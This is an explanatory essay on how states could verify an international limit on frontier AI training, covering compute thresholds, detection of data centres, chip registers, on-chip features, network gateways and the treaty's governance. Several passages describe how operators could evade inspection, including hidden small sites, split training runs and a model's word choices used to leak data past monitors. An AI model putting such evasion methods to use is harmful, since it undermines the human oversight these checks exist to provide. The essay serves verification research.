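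Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor. China makes some notable AI chips of its own, but for now inspectors could watch most of the world's production at a handful of sites.

The number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it will be. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer to limit what models can do, but that nobody can predict this confidently before training. Their draft treaty would instead ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments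 to halt the development of superintelligence.

### How long a training run takes

Researchers use Nvidia's H100 chip as a yardstick. It can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so a training run might get 40% of that. The length of a run is then

days = operations ÷ (chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. A data centre with 100,000 chips does 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and needs 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, for a run of 10²⁶ operations. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about 290 days.

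Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, which is a kilowatt per chip.

| H100 chips | Power | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 290 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 290 days |

Newer chips shorten these times. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, on sale since late 2024, do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a rack of 72 draws about 120 kilowatts. A data centre with 100,000 of them would finish 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days, and 40,000 would match the speed of 100,000 H100s while drawing about 67 megawatts, not counting cooling. Nvidia has since announced faster chips. A rule based on the number of chips would therefore get looser every year, which is why Scher and colleagues measure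 speed in "H100-equivalents".

The result also depends on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days, whereas the formula above gives 18 days. They assume that the chips run at 50% of their peak and use less precise numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast. Both answers are right under their own assumptions, but a delegate who heard one from each side might conclude that one side was lying.

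Algorithms also improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given ability falls to a third each year. After three years at that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴, and 10,000 H100s could train it in 11 days.

### What a state can observe from outside

Any government can buy satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. A building that holds 10,000 H100s can be as small as 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. An automated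 classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

The limit therefore determines how much a state can check on its own. Under a limit of 10²⁶ operations, a violator using H100s needs either a site that satellites can find or several years. Under a limit of 10²⁴, a violator needs only 1,000 of the chips for a month, in a building that looks like many others. A delegation could work this out before the talks began, and might reasonably accept a higher limit that it could help to police. But if a developer can split one run between many small sites, as Harack and colleagues assume will become practical, even the higher limit gives less protection.

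Electricity records show large loads that stay flat day and night, which can indicate a data center. A state can examine its own grid, but needs a foreign utility's cooperation to examine another's. The pattern is also ambiguous because cryptocurrency mines use power in the same way, and American officials have identified 137 of them.

Trade and company records show who owns chips more often than where the chips are. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes its data, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located data centres that hold only about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody can rule out a hidden site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

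None of these sources reveals what the chips are computing. Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that also examines network traffic and chip activity has identified training with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperated, but no one has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared work is what the operator says it is and checking that there is no undeclared work. Outsiders can help search for undeclared sites, but only the owner can give inspectors access to a declared one.

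### Chip registers and inspections

The simplest method is to keep a list of chips. Under the draft treaty, each member would have 120 days to declare every cluster faster than 16 H100s, including the location, type and serial numbers of its chips, and would update the list every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Members would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and would count a broken chip as working until they had certified its destruction.

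Inspectors could check a list of chips by sampling, as the IAEA does with containers. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips but has moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. The IAEA's formula gives a sample of 230 chips for a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. Any ministry could repeat the calculation, but it would have to trust the inspectors to tell a real serial number from a copied one, and it would need other evidence that the list was complete. The UN scientific advisers' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

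Registers are also close to ready. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what, and think governments could introduce them in about a year. The US export control agency, the exporters or accredited outside auditors could carry out the checks. Because the checks would enforce American rules on foreign buyers, a state that hosts American chips would be inspected before it had any right to request an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald think the same methods could later help monitor international agreements. If a host state had trained its own officials as accredited auditors, it would already have inspectors.

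### Security features inside the chips

A chip can also help verify how it is used. The maker stores a secret key in each chip at the factory. When the chip starts up, it uses the key to sign a statement of which software it is running, and anyone with the maker's matching public key can check the signature. Some versions of this already protect cloud customers. A more ambitious design would count operations and stop the chip once it used up its allowance. Ansari describes one with 10,000 small security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, which together would take up less than 1% of an H100.

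H100 chips already count their own operations, but engineers included the counters to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. Leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop tamper-resistant counters, which would take another four years to come into wide use. A framework agreed by late 2027, as Guterres wants, could not rely on them at first.

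Nvidia would design these features and TSMC would manufacture them, with Chinese companies doing the same for Chinese chips. A state that makes no chips could verify a signature in a second, but the signature proves only that the maker's key produced it. Someone at the company could have kept a copy of the key or left a backdoor in the chip. Baker and colleagues want open designs that outsiders can vet, and a reliable way to compare a scanned chip with its published design. Researchers cannot yet do this comparison reliably for modern chips. If they learn how, a university with the right microscopes could audit chips that its country cannot make.

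Some of these features would also control the chip. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could together remotely switch off chips anywhere if they could not verify compliance. A government that ran its hospitals on such chips would want to know who could switch them off and what evidence they would need first.

### Monitoring devices and network taps

Governments could instead attach separate devices to data centres that already exist. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. It works in four steps:

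1. The gateway overwrites unused parts of each data packet with random values and sends packets out on a fixed schedule, so that the operator cannot hide messages in either.
2. It computes a checksum of the contents and sends only the checksum to the inspectors.
3. The operator stores the contents.
4. Later, the inspectors choose checksums at random, and the operator has to produce data that match and show that declared work explains them.

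Inspectors who check 3,200 randomly chosen records have a 96% chance of catching an operator who has misreported one record in a thousand (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96), however many records there are. A site with 100,000 H100s does about 10²⁶ operations a month. If every record covered the same amount of work, the misreported thousandth would be about 10²³ operations, a tenth of the draft treaty's limit.

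The inspectors and the operator don't have to trust the same processor, a need that information barriers never eliminated. Each side supplies some of the parts. Simple glass splitters in the cables give each side a copy of the light, so the operator can confirm that only checksums leave and the inspectors can confirm that nobody has altered them. To produce the random values, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so the result is random as long as one side is honest.

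Cankaya and colleagues designed this scheme for two parties, but the mathematics would allow more. A third state could add its own number to the mix and receive the checksums through another splitter, which would give it evidence that did not depend on either power's honesty. In the warhead experiments, by contrast, other states would have had to trust the inspector's coin toss. The third state would still need engineers who understood the equipment and a way to follow up a checksum that did not match.

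Information can still leak out through a model's answers. When several words are almost equally likely, the operator can choose between them to encode a message, at a rate of about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the operator could send 40 million bits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes a model's output exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published such software.

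The gateway also cannot detect secret work if the results stay in the building or leave by a hidden radio, so inspectors would have to watch the site itself. Nobody has built the gateway yet. A simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a single line at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits. Other engineers have built similar filters that run at that speed. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration would need only one AI server, the gateway and a second server to check the results, and would cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team. Many countries without a frontier lab could afford to run one.

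Power meters and other sensors could estimate how hard the chips are working. An inspector would add up the operations in the declared work and compare the total with what the site could have done, but the comparison is imprecise. Over 30 days, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak do about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations. If they could be running at anywhere from 35% to 45%, the total could be off by 1.3 × 10²⁴ in either direction, which is more than the draft treaty's limit. Baker and colleagues list better estimates of this percentage among the unsolved problems.

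### Recomputing samples in a jointly verified data centre

A matching checksum shows that the operator has not changed a record since the gateway saw it. To check whether the declared calculation produced that record, somebody has to run the calculation again. The operator will not let foreign inspectors do this on their own machines, because the inspectors would see the model. Harack and colleagues propose a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust. The operator would send the sampled data there encrypted, computers would repeat the work, and the inspectors would learn only whether the results matched and whether the work followed the rules. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, such techniques let one side be sure the correct code ran on the correct data while seeing only the result.

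The joint data centre could be small. Repeating a thousandth of the work of 100,000 chips would keep about 100 chips busy, which would use around 100 kilowatts. The centre might have to be larger if the sampled work could run only on thousands of connected chips, or if the inspectors needed the answer quickly.

Both sides would have to agree on who designed and guarded the building, who supplied the chips and who wrote the software. A third state could inspect the building and its seals, and could send in test jobs with known answers, including some that break the rules. It would have more trouble checking the chips. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited progress over the same period in verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons.

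Other parts of this field are at an even earlier stage. In the online working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the author deliberately makes confident claims so that experts will correct them.

### Checks that rely on people

Large training projects involve many people, and some of them may talk. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence the methods that governments could use soonest, because they need no new technology. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

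The draft treaty would cancel any contract that stops staff from reporting violations, and would have members offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

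A small country could run a confidential reporting channel or take in a whistleblower as easily as a large one. It might attract more reports, since an American engineer could hesitate to contact Beijing. But it would need someone who could judge whether a report made technical sense. Intelligence is the hardest of these sources for third states to use, because agencies rarely reveal how they know something, as the IAEA's members found over Iraq and Iran.

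### What Chinese and Western researchers have proposed together

In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They discuss how to turn goals for AI governance into specific, checkable claims. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity. They also discuss how the US and China could develop verification methods that both trust, and call for more research, testing and contact with officials and companies.

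Their joint authorship is evidence that specialists in both countries can agree on the problem. Other Chinese writers have made similar arguments. Dong wants tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and notes that cryptography can prove such facts to outsiders without revealing the model. Neither paper commits a government to anything, and the joint paper is about cooperation between two countries.

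### The place of other states in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues want every country to join their treaty, but they give most of the power to an Executive Council that would begin with two members, the United States and China. The council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the technical body that ran the system. They argue that a small council could respond faster, and they would allow it to admit other states. They expect states to negotiate their seats based on their leverage.

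| Matter | United States and China | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring data | Receive everything the technical body has | No general right to see it |
| Training runs above 10²² operations | Their inspectors approve each one in writing, on site | Need that approval, even on their own territory |
| Challenge inspections | Both must agree before one takes place | May request one |
| Chip-making equipment | Both must agree to any transfer | Need that agreement to buy it |
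| Definition of restricted research | A representative each, and a veto | A representative each |
| Budget | Pay all of it | Pay nothing unless they join the council |

Other members would have some protection. A state accused of a breach could refuse particular inspectors, and a state that raised a concern would get an answer within five days. The council could also invite selected members to its discussions and show them sensitive information.

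The draft's rule on challenge inspections is its weakest point for states other than the United States and China. Scher and colleagues say they modelled it on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council votes to stop it. In the draft, however, an inspection goes ahead only if both council members agree, so the United States could block one in Nevada and China could block one in Guizhou. Each would still have a full copy of the data to compare with its own intelligence, while Brazil and Kenya, which also have intelligence agencies, would have no right to that copy.

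Members could also take "protective actions", including sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes, against a state that was building superintelligence. The other members would agree not to treat these actions as aggression. A government without experts would have to accept an attack on a data centre, perhaps in a neighbouring country, based on evidence it might never have seen. Scher and colleagues would require the attacker to publish its reasons and the council to review the attack, but the council would include the states most able to carry out such attacks.

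### Proposals for an international inspectorate

Others would give the task to an agency that answers to all its members. Ansari describes Belfield's proposal for an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA and a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Another group has proposed a "pause button" that combines registers, caps on computation, and chips that stop working without a valid licence. Ansari points out that all these plans depend on tools that do not yet work well enough. He suggests that the tools need not be unbreakable, as long as they show when someone has tampered with them, like an IAEA seal.

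The size of such an agency would depend on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low. Inspecting these data centres would be a task about as large as the IAEA's, which monitors over 700 nuclear facilities. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, though many contain no AI chips. An agency with the IAEA's 275 or so travelling inspectors could not visit them all regularly, and would need remote monitoring that does not exist yet.

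### Roles open to states without a frontier lab

Harack and colleagues consider putting the joint data centre in a neutral country. The host would supply a building, electricity, guards and a legal guarantee that neither side could seize the equipment. In return, it could ask for its own engineers to work there and learn how the system works. Without them, the host would gain little technical knowledge. But both powers would suspect the host's intelligence service, and spies from other countries would have a new target.

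South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands make products that the leading powers need. South Korean companies know how much fast memory they sell. An H100 carries five stacks of it, so secretly making a million of these chips would take five million stacks. The South Korean government could compare memory sales with the number of declared chips without asking Washington or Beijing. Because most states have no such product, South Korea also has more to bargain with, and could make its cooperation conditional on a seat on the council. But American export rules already restrict what these countries may sell, and their companies would not want to reveal their customers' orders.

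Someone has to take apart monitoring devices and look for hidden functions, and states that do not make the chips could do this work. Norway's work with Britain on the information barrier showed that a state without the sensitive technology can help to design such equipment. Many university laboratories could test the optical components that matter most for trust in Cankaya and colleagues' gateway. Auditors could also try to defeat the design, which needs testing of this kind by specialists in computer and physical security. In a 2026 report, IFP, an American think tank, recommended that countries with national AI institutes build technical capacity for AI verification together. That would include Kenya and Singapore but leave out most countries, unless the institutes invited others.

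A vote on a governing board gives a state access to files and a say over inspections, but it is of little use if nobody in the state can interpret the files. Members of the IAEA's board voted on Iran largely along alliance lines, and members of an AI board might do the same. A board member that also held a technical role would have engineers who could explain the evidence to its ambassador.

### Whether a deal between two powers is enough

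One argument for leaving verification to the United States and China is that they have 90% of the computing power in the largest known clusters and nearly all the frontier labs. Both can judge the evidence, and each has a strong interest in catching the other's violations. Two parties can settle a dispute faster than 193, and companies would show their secrets to fewer people. The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are an encouraging precedent, because the two governments inspected each other for decades without an international agency, and other countries benefited from the reductions. If the United States and China do restrain themselves, countries such as Brazil are safer even if they have not seen the verification data.

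A modest bilateral deal is also the most likely to happen soon. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", an approach it calls modest and pragmatic. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite accusations of AI theft. Bringing in more governments now could slow the talks or give one side an excuse to leave.

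The arms-control comparison fails in one respect because the two governments owned their missiles, whereas AI chips belong to companies with data centres in many countries, and those countries would have to let inspectors in. The 1980s treaty on intermediate-range missiles also needed the consent of the European states that hosted American missiles, but those states mostly wanted the missiles gone. A government that used tax breaks to attract a foreign data centre may ask foreign officials to justify closing it.

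The two powers might also agree to overlook each other's breaches, if each decided that its own military projects mattered more than the rule. Their mutual inspections, however thorough, would then reassure nobody else, and only a third party with its own evidence could notice the collusion. That party might need only copies of the checksums, a share in the random choices and a few engineers at the joint data centre, which would make collusion much riskier.

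The two-power case also weakens over time. Scher and colleagues, who would give the two powers most of the authority, estimate that a bilateral halt without worldwide enforcement would hold only until the next developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. As training gets cheaper, more countries will be able to break a limit, and the two powers will need those countries to accept inspections, keep registers and report what they find. A government that has helped to check data centres in the United States and China will find it easier to justify opening its own to inspection.
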